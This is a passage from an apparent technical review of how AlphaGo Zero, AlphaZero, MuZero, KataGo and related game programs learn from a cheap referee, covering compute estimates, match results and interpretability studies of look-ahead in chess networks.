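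Wu describes a conflict between the policy and value targets. Short searches produce more games, which give the value more results to learn from, but they barely change the policy. KataGo runs a full search on a quarter of its turns, records only those turns for training, and plays the rest quickly. In test runs of about two days, a version without this mixture needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

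KataGo also uses more of the referee's output than the win or loss. To determine the winner, a scoring program has to work out who owns each point and the winning margin, and KataGo's network learns to predict both. Without these extra training targets, it needed about 1.65 times as much training. Wu's explanation is that a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, while the ownership of each point does. AlphaGo Zero learned without this extra information, so it isn't necessary, but it can speed up learning considerably.

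### Expert Iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) independently developed the same loop and called it Expert Iteration. The original version, which had a policy but no value output, appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published. The paper describes the tree search as an expert and the network as its apprentice. The search slowly finds good moves for one position at a time. The network learns to imitate those moves, generalises to positions it has not seen, and then strengthens the search by guiding it towards promising moves.

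Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of the loop separately, using Hex on a 9×9 board. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose and another to predict the whole distribution of visits. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on the distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, enough to win about 57% of games. They attribute the gain to the smaller penalty that this training gives for confusing two moves that the search found nearly equal.

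The apprentice also makes the expert stronger. A search with the trained policy won 97% of its games against the same search without one. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search.

Anthony and colleagues' most useful result on sparse feedback is a comparison of Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, which learns from wins and losses alone. REINFORCE makes the moves of a won game more likely and those of a lost game less likely, without using a search to identify the good ones. Both methods started from the same network, with the same architecture, and were allowed the same number of network evaluations. Expert Iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily in all five training runs. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the search also keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent, because the search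 considers several replies to each move. The experiment covers one small game and a network that had already learned to imitate a search, so it does not show how far REINFORCE would get in Go from random play.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found a similar difference in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They compared MuZero, their new successor to AlphaZero, with a version that learned from rewards without any search, which learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal, but the version without search also had to play without it, so the comparison mixes the effect of search on learning with its effect on play. Both experiments suggest that AlphaGo Zero's success depended heavily on having a search to learn from, and that search used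 the rules engine for more than deciding who won.

### Naming the winner and simulating moves

The rules engine determines the winner only once per game, but it also serves as a perfect simulator throughout every search. A judge normally gives much less help. A tennis umpire announces who won the point but can't tell the players where the ball would have gone if they had hit it differently. If strong play had required a perfect simulator, AlphaGo Zero would be weak evidence about judges who only give verdicts.

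MuZero tests this by learning the simulator. One part of its network turns the current board into a hidden state, a list of numbers that has no prescribed meaning and need not represent the board. Another part takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state, and a third predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. The search works as it does in AlphaZero, except that it moves through hidden states instead of boards. For training, the program feeds in five consecutive moves from a real game, one at a time, and adjusts the network so that at every step the policy matches the search's distribution over moves and the value matches the result of the game.

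The search can therefore go wrong in ways that AlphaZero's cannot. It may consider illegal moves, although the network soon learns not to propose moves that never occur in its games. It may also continue past the end of a game, where the network has to learn to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model still worked well in Go when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. But in Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. A learned simulator seems to work best in games with rules as regular as Go's.

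The MuZero paper's abstract describes the program as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of the search beyond its root but not of the training as a whole. A real rules engine still updated the board after every move, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and determined the winner of each game. MuZero therefore shows that self-play in Go doesn't need a perfect simulator inside the search. It doesn't show what happens when the reported results are unreliable, because its value output was trained on results that were always correct.

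### What one game costs the players and the referee

One can estimate the computation in a game of self-play from Silver and colleagues' description of the network, though they do not report the figure. Almost all the computation is in convolutions, layers that compute each point's new values from the 3×3 area around it. In the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, an initial convolution is followed by 19 blocks of two convolutions each. Each of these 38 convolutions takes 256 numbers at each of the board's 361 points and produces 256 new ones, which requires 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 213 million, multiplications and as many additions. One evaluation of the network therefore takes about 16 billion operations. The paper also describes this version as having 20 residual blocks, which would bring the total to 17 billion.

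With 1,600 evaluations a move and 200 moves a game, one game takes about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations. The 200 is an assumption, because the paper gives only the limit of 722 moves. KataGo's figures suggest that it is reasonable. KataGo recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, and those positions were a quarter of the turns played, so a game averaged about 230 moves. Some of those games were on smaller boards.

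To score the final board, the referee visits 361 points and checks up to four neighbours of each, for which ten thousand operations is a generous estimate. Simulating moves takes far more work, because 1,600 simulations for each of 200 moves add about 320,000 new positions to the search. If playing a move and listing the legal replies also takes about ten thousand operations, the simulations take about $3 \times 10^9$ operations. A program that replays every path from the root would need perhaps ten times as many.

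| Work in one game | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Evaluating positions with the network | $5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Simulating moves in the search | $3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Scoring the final board | $10^{4}$ |

The players use about 500 billion times as much computation as the referee needs to name the winner, and more than a million times as much as the rules engine needs to simulate moves. Both jobs take little computation by comparison, but the referee gives one verdict per game while the rules engine gives about 320,000 answers. A person who took a minute over each answer would need more than seven months without a break. MuZero simulates moves with a neural network instead of a rules engine. Each simulated move takes 16 residual blocks, or roughly 14 billion operations, compared with a few thousand for a rules engine.

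These figures measure the computation AlphaGo Zero used, which may be far more than strong play requires. Wu estimates that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the self-play computation. Even if each AlphaGo Zero game had needed only a fiftieth of the computation, playing it would still have taken about ten billion times as much computation as scoring the board.

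## What the AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero experiments showed

Between 2015 and 2018, DeepMind's Go programs came to rely on less and less human knowledge. This makes the later programs better evidence about the referee, because fewer other things could explain their strength. The sequence includes AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program from January 2017:

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
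|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to imitate | Yes | Yes, at the start | No | No |
| Hand-made Go features | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry of the board | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules for simulating moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented the original AlphaGo, which used one network to select moves and another to evaluate positions. The first network initially learned to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It then played against itself and adjusted its moves to win more often. The second network learned to predict the winners of self-play games. During a search, AlphaGo combined this prediction with the results of rollouts, which are fast games that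 a much simpler program plays to the end so that the referee can score them.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The referee contributed to these wins by deciding the self-play games and scoring the rollouts. But AlphaGo had first been trained to imitate experts, which narrowed its choices to the few moves worth considering, and game results were needed only to improve on that. AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence about how far a program can get with the referee alone.

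### The two training runs of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts all at once. Silver and colleagues trained it twice from random play. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Sixty-four GPUs (graphics processors) updated the network, but self-play needed much more hardware. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if games averaged 200 moves, roughly 1,500 must have been in progress at any moment.

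AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played 100 games between the two, using the version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol and the time limits from that match, which gave each side two hours followed by three extra periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, running on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

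For the second run, DeepMind doubled the number of blocks in the network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 under the same time limits. Master was a much harder opponent than AlphaGo Lee and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. The match is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero didn't need any of the three, but it doesn't show that any one of them did harm, because the programs differed in all three at once.

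Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move, in which AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185 Elo, Master 4,858, AlphaGo Lee 3,739 and the version that beat Fan Hui 3,144. The gap between the first two implies that AlphaGo Zero would win 87% of its games against Master, close to the result of the long match. Ratings based only on games between related programs tend to be too high, so the researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players.

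Earlier research had suggested that self-play might oscillate, or that the program might forget what it had learned. Silver and colleagues saw neither, and AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training. This is some evidence against the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. But the rating came from games against other versions of the same program and a few older programs, so a weakness that none of these opponents could exploit would not have lowered it.

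AlphaGo Zero's play also changed during the first run. After three hours, it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its moves took some account of territory and of which groups were alive. It discovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favor variations that were previously unknown. Unlike human beginners, who learn about ladders early, it learned them only much later in training. It may have learned them so slowly from final game results because a ladder can run across the whole board before its outcome becomes clear.

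### Self-play compared with learning from human games

The 100–0 score does not measure the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, in which each block adds a correction to its input, improved play by more than 600 Elo. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, the two changes added about 1,200 Elo with no change in training data.

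A second experiment kept the design fixed and changed what the network learned from. Silver and colleagues trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves and results in games from KGS, an online Go server used mainly by amateurs. They then tested both networks on professional games. The middle column gives the share of positions in which the network's favourite move was the one the professional played:

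| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

On the scale in the last column, a network that always predicted an even game would have an error of 0.25. The self-play networks predicted the winners of human games better than the network trained on human games did, despite being trained on none. (A sentence in the manuscript contradicts this, but the figures in its table support it.) The self-play networks were worse at predicting the human players' moves.

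The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours and ended up far stronger. The weaker player's network was better at predicting human moves, which can happen because predicting professional moves well includes predicting mistakes. The self-play network had learned to predict what a search would choose, and its top-ranked moves differed from the professionals' in about half of the positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play.

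The human-trained network learned mostly from amateurs' games, and for each position it was trained only on the move the human played, whereas the self-play network was trained on how a search had divided its visits among all the moves. The result therefore shows only that self-play with a search beats imitating the available human games. A network that imitated much stronger players, or had richer information about each position, might have done better.

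### One method for three games

Go suits AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network because the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. Chess and shogi suit it less well. Pawns move only forward, some moves are legal only from certain squares, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. In shogi, players can also return captured pieces to the board as their own. Shogi has about $10^{71}$ possible positions, compared with $10^{47}$ for chess, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

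AlphaZero tested whether AlphaGo Zero's success depended on this fit. DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, using the same algorithm and network design. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, appeared in December 2017. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in *Science*, titled *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

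| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Result of 100 games, 2017 | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Training time, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Result, 2018 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% won | 61% won |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, mainly because of the hardware. In both 2017 and 2018, 5,000 TPUs generated the self-play games, so four hours amounted to more than two years of work for a single TPU. At a steady rate, the program would have played about 19 million games by then. It still started from random moves and learned the value of pieces, the openings and the endgame from only the rules and the results of its games. In 2018, Silver and colleagues reported that independent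 training runs all reached similar strength, so the success did not depend on one lucky run.

In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero from the first, three-day run, not the one that had trained for 40 days, though DeepMind's post *AlphaZero* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero as the strongest Go player known. The match still shows that the method works without telling the program about the board's symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had turned every training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, while AlphaZero had to learn each orientation separately. In 2017 AlphaZero also trained on about four times as many games as its opponent, so it may have made up for the missing knowledge with more computation.

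Strong human players found long-term planning in AlphaZero's games. Matthew Sadler, a chess grandmaster who studied thousands of them with Natasha Regan, says in the DeepMind post that traditional engines can drift in positions with "no concrete and calculable solution", and that AlphaZero excels there. It often gave up pieces early for an advantage that mattered only much later. In shogi, Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, noted that it moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory. The referee's code contains nothing about such plans. DeepMind invited these experts to comment, and they did not judge the games blind, but the moves they describe are on record, so anyone can check them.

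### The dispute over the 2017 Stockfish match

AlphaZero's 28 wins without a loss against Stockfish 8 attracted the most attention, but the match conditions left room for doubt. Stockfish 8 was the previous year's champion, and a newer version might have done better. Both programs also had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to move quickly in simple positions and save time for difficult ones.

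Another objection was that Stockfish had too little memory. Chess programs keep a table of positions they have examined so that they don't have to analyse them again. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute, and its table had one gigabyte, which is about a quarter of a byte for each position examined in a minute. Many of those positions were repeats, but the table must still have overwritten useful results constantly. The hardware was also hard to compare, because Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads and AlphaZero on four TPUs.

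For the 2018 article, DeepMind changed most of these conditions. Each side had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds a move, and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in its own championship. The main match of 1,000 games was still against the 2016 champion. AlphaZero also beat the newest development version of Stockfish as of 13 January 2018, and a version with a strong book of prepared opening moves. AlphaZero won another match from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship, and beat Stockfish from each of the common human openings that DeepMind tried. The main text of the article does not give the size of the memory table.

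No test can fully settle the question of hardware, since Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero is designed for them. But Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero with less thinking time than its opponents. With a tenth of the time, it still beat Stockfish, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. With a hundredth of the time, it won 46% of its games against Elmo. The result against Stockfish therefore can't be explained by an advantage in computing power of up to about ten times.

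AlphaZero's lead was smaller under the new conditions. Counting draws as half a point, it scored 64% in 2017 and 57% in 2018, or leads of about 100 and 50 Elo. The 2017 match had only 100 games, so that lead could be off by more than 30 Elo in either direction, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The critics were probably right that the original conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but it still won under fair conditions.

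The dispute does little to weaken the claim that a cheap referee can suffice for superhuman play. Chess programs had been stronger than any human for years, so AlphaZero would have been superhuman even if it had lost to Stockfish by a modest margin. The result is also weak evidence of how close AlphaZero came to perfect play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with optimal play, but 839 draws in 1,000 games are as consistent with two flawed players who rarely find each other's mistakes as with two nearly perfect ones.

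### What people still supplied

The papers describe AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning from a blank slate, but both list knowledge that the designers built in. AlphaZero received the rules for simulating moves, an input shaped like the board, and facts about a chess game that the pieces on the board don't show, such as whether castling is still legal and how many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. DeepMind also ended chess and shogi games that went on too long and counted them as draws, a small addition to the ordinary rules for deciding the result.

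AlphaZero could do without some of this help. For chess, its policy normally described a move in two parts, a starting square and a type of movement such as a knight's jump. When DeepMind used a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower, but the final program was almost as strong. The success of the same network architecture in chess and shogi likewise suggests that matching the network closely to the game is helpful but not essential.

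The search and the learning procedure were a larger contribution. Researchers had invented Monte Carlo tree search for computer Go and spent a decade refining it. Residual networks came from image recognition. DeepMind used an automatic optimiser to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings for playing strength, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. AlphaZero reused the same settings for every game, except for the amount of random exploration and the learning-rate schedule. The optimiser had chosen those settings for Go, so AlphaZero still benefited from earlier experiments.

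People chose a learning method they had reason to think would work on board games, and they could see from match results when a change had helped. This didn't tell the program which Go or chess moves are good, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the referee was the only outside source of judgement about play, but it does limit what "only the rules" can mean. Someone who wants to use a weak judge for another task would also need to find a learning method that suits it.

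### ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo

Three later projects repeated the training outside DeepMind and published their code and networks. The first, Facebook's ELF OpenGo (2019), followed AlphaZero closely. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it trained for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the top 30 professionals. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the final version was about 150 Elo stronger.

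Leela Zero relied on computing time that volunteers donated over several years. Its last networks were much stronger than ELF in games with equal numbers of visits, but they were twice as deep and therefore slower. Although Leela Zero had separate code, it was not a fully independent replication, because its training data at several points included games by ELF's networks. Wu notes that these games probably sped up its learning, and that bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of the run.

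KataGo also started from random play, and it surpassed ELF's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It played 4.2 million games, fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in its first run. Wu held three matches of 400 games between KataGo and ELF. KataGo won 239 games in the match with 1,600 visits a move for each program, and 246 and 254 in the two matches with equal thinking time. These results imply a lead of roughly 70 to 100 Elo, with an uncertainty of about 36 points.

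| Program | Self-play computation, by Wu's estimate |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | 1.4 GPU-years |

The first figure may be too low. If all 5,000 TPUs ran for the 13 days that the 2018 article gives for Go, the total would be almost 180 TPU-years. The rows are also hard to compare exactly because they involve different kinds of chips. KataGo and ELF used the same kind of GPU, so the finding that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's compute is well supported. Wu estimates that KataGo needed at most a tenth of Leela Zero's. He adds that several people had used his code to train networks to strong or top amateur level within days on a single GPU. Learning from the rules therefore doesn't require as much compute as AlphaZero used.

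The replications make it very unlikely that the DeepMind results depended on an unreported trick or a favourable choice of opponents. But all three copied the same basic method, so they confirm that it works in Go and provide little evidence about other ways of learning from a referee.

KataGo's training continued after the 19-day run. Since late 2020, volunteers have contributed games to a public run that has produced a series of stronger networks. Researchers have used these later networks to study attacks on Go programs, and some of the networks have been trained specifically to resist such attacks. Wu measured each technique's contribution in the earlier version, so the proportions may be different for the recent ones.

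### Where KataGo learned from more than the winner

With KataGo's extra training targets, each game on a full-sized board provides 361 ownership labels and a score in addition to the winner. In Wu's two-day test runs, a version without these targets finished 190 Elo weaker than the full program.

KataGo's network also gets help from its inputs, which include the number of liberties of each group, marks for stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder, and a map of areas that a simple algorithm has proved safe. In the same test, removing these features and two small shortcuts for ending games lowered KataGo's rating by 161 Elo and made training take 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The ladder marks are Go knowledge that people chose to supply, and they cover a tactic that AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn.

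The other measured improvements need no knowledge of Go and no extra information from the referee:

| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Exploring unlikely moves more, and removing that exploration from the policy target | 1.25 times |

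Wu multiplies all the measured factors to get a total of about 9.1. The general techniques contribute a factor of about 3.6, the ownership and score targets 1.65, and the Go features and shortcuts 1.55. Wu suspects the true total is higher because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Most of KataGo's advantage therefore seems to come from better learning rather than more detailed feedback from the referee.

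The score affects KataGo in a second way that this test does not measure separately. AlphaGo Zero only tried to win, and was indifferent between winning by half a point and by fifty. KataGo's search also tries to win by more. If $x$ is the final margin, $x_0$ the margin the network expected when the search began, and $b$ the width of the board, it maximises the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

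The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards extra points, but never adds or subtracts more than $c$, which was 0.5 at the start of training and 0.4 later. On a 19×19 board with $c = 0.5$, a result 19 points better than expected is worth an extra 0.25. That is as valuable as raising the chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, so KataGo will sometimes accept a slightly riskier position for a larger margin. A certain win always counts for more than a certain loss. Wu introduced this reward to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games.

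The game results KataGo trains on are also more reliable than AlphaGo Zero's, because KataGo plays every game to the end instead of resigning. It uses fewer search visits once one side is clearly losing, so the extra moves take little compute.

The referee already computes all of this information to find the winner, so providing it takes little extra computation. KataGo is therefore as good evidence as AlphaZero that a cheap referee can suffice for superhuman play, although its ladder and safety features weaken the case that the rules alone were enough. The form of the feedback matters more when extending the result to a human judge. The judge in Irving and colleagues' debate decides only which side won. A judge who also marked which claims had survived would be closer to KataGo's referee, but would have to make many more judgements, any of which could be wrong. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo are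 better precedents for a judge who gives only a verdict, and they needed far more computation than KataGo to learn from that feedback.

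## Whether the strength lies in the network or in the search

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without the tree search by entering it in their tournament, which allowed five seconds a move. The network alone played whichever move its policy rated highest. It reached 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 for the full program.

A player who trails by $d$ Elo points can expect to win a share of

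$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

of the games. For a gap of 2,130 points, that is about one game in 210,000. Nobody has played a match that long, and such a wide gap depends on results against programs in between, so the figure only means that the network alone would practically never win.

The network alone was still a strong player. By the same formula, it would win 37% of its games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 GPUs, but only 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol. So AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed search during play to be superhuman.

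Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, in a tournament with 400 games for each pair of players:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
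| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A value network can only choose a move by comparing the positions that the legal moves lead to, so the middle column already involves looking one move ahead. Looking one move ahead makes AlphaZero 215 Elo stronger than its policy alone, and the full search adds another 478. The policies alone would score about 2% and 4% against their own full programs, counting draws as half. The gaps are smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, but this doesn't show that search matters less in chess, because AlphaGo Zero probably ran thousands of simulations in its five seconds.

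Without search, Leela's policy network is 515 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's and only 178 Elo weaker than AlphaZero with search. A better network can evidently provide much of the strength that an earlier one gained from search.

### Exchanging search for training in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots then played 1,024 games. Jones set the zero of the rating scale at the strength of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and the best networks played as well as it did.

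Strength rose smoothly with training. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo, from the point where a network first improved on random play until it played almost perfectly. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

All the networks had trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Using snapshots for the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search at play time from one position to 512. With ten times as much training computation, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation at play time. This held down to a search of one position, where the network chooses the move alone. At that rate, a 64-fold saving at play time requires about 34 times as much training, because $15^{1.54} \approx 64$ and $10^{1.54} \approx 34$.

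Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. Training is done only once, however, so a program that will play many games benefits from more training and less search.

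A program that uses more training in place of search during play still depends on search. Every move in its training games also required a search, so more training means more searching before the game, and the results end up in the network's parameters.

Later work supports the smooth trends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's measurements and accurately predicted how strong a player would be with larger searches than those used for the fit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results that Neumann and Gros obtained for Connect Four and Pentago. They express playing strength as a number $\gamma$, defined so that player 1 beats player 2 with probability

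$$\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2},$$

and found that $\gamma$ grows as a power of the training computation. Jones's 500 Elo for each factor of ten corresponds to a power of 500/400, or 1.25. Neumann and Gros also found that strength grows with the size of the network. These results concern training and network size, however, and the exchange rate between training and search comes from Hex on a 9×9 board. Applied to AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, it would imply that about 500 times as much training could replace the search, but there is little reason to trust the rate in a game so much larger.

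### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

The ratings don't show what a network computes when it picks a strong move without searching. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way from the board to a move. They trained small models, called probes, to predict quantities such as king safety from those activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the network must represent the information in a form that is easy to read.

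Probes of the trained network could accurately predict many human concepts, although nothing in AlphaZero's training had rewarded human-like play. McGrath and colleagues also found that the network's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the point in training when many of these concepts became predictable.

Probing doesn't change anything in the network, so it can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. The network might compute king safety as a by-product of something else. Probing for human concepts also can't reveal strategies that humans have no name for.

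Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such strategies. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched its activations for directions that could explain its plans in those positions. They kept only concepts that another AI system could learn and that differed from patterns in human games. To test whether people could also learn the concepts, they turned each one into a set of chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters, with parts of AlphaZero's search as explanations.

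Grandmasters could understand and apply some of these concepts, which suggests that AlphaZero's training produced strategic knowledge that is useful outside the program. But four players are too few to estimate how much people can learn from it. The explanations also included lines from the search, so the experiment can't separate knowledge in the network from what the search found. Schut and colleagues considered only concepts that correspond to a single sparse direction in the activations, and only one concept per plan.

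### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

The best evidence that a network can look ahead on its own comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied Leela's policy network with the tree search turned off. The network is a transformer, the kind used in language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its 15 layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one square to another.

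In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network chooses the knight move because it predicts the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice.

They tested this by activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original board. If the correct move on the original board then became much less likely, the original activations on that square held information the network needed.

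In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the destination of the first move matter for obvious reasons. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a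 probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The interventions make this stronger evidence than probing alone, but the evidence covers a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does, and could not describe the full procedure it uses.

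This version of Leela had learned from the results of an earlier model's searches. A network can predict those results more easily if it can work out some of the continuation itself, which may be why look-ahead developed.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Information about the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most kinds of five-move puzzle. A probe could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests this is close to the network's limit. In 609 other puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This is some evidence that the network compares alternatives.

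Cruz also found that the effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved and with whether the line ended in checkmate. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was especially important for checkmates. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The experiments also used the same network as the original study, so they don't show that other chess networks look ahead in the same way.

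### When the network finds the right move and rejects it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They calculated what Leela's policy would be if the network stopped after each layer. In their tournament, the policy was rated 1,082 after the eleventh layer, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last. But in many puzzles, the correct move was the policy's top choice at an earlier layer and not in the final output.

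Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. They found that information about future moves was present in the network and still affected its output. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The later layers seemed to shift the output towards safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

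To test whether a preference for safety overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some that it had solved before. These results support the explanation but do not show how the network implements the preference. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but intervened on only one.

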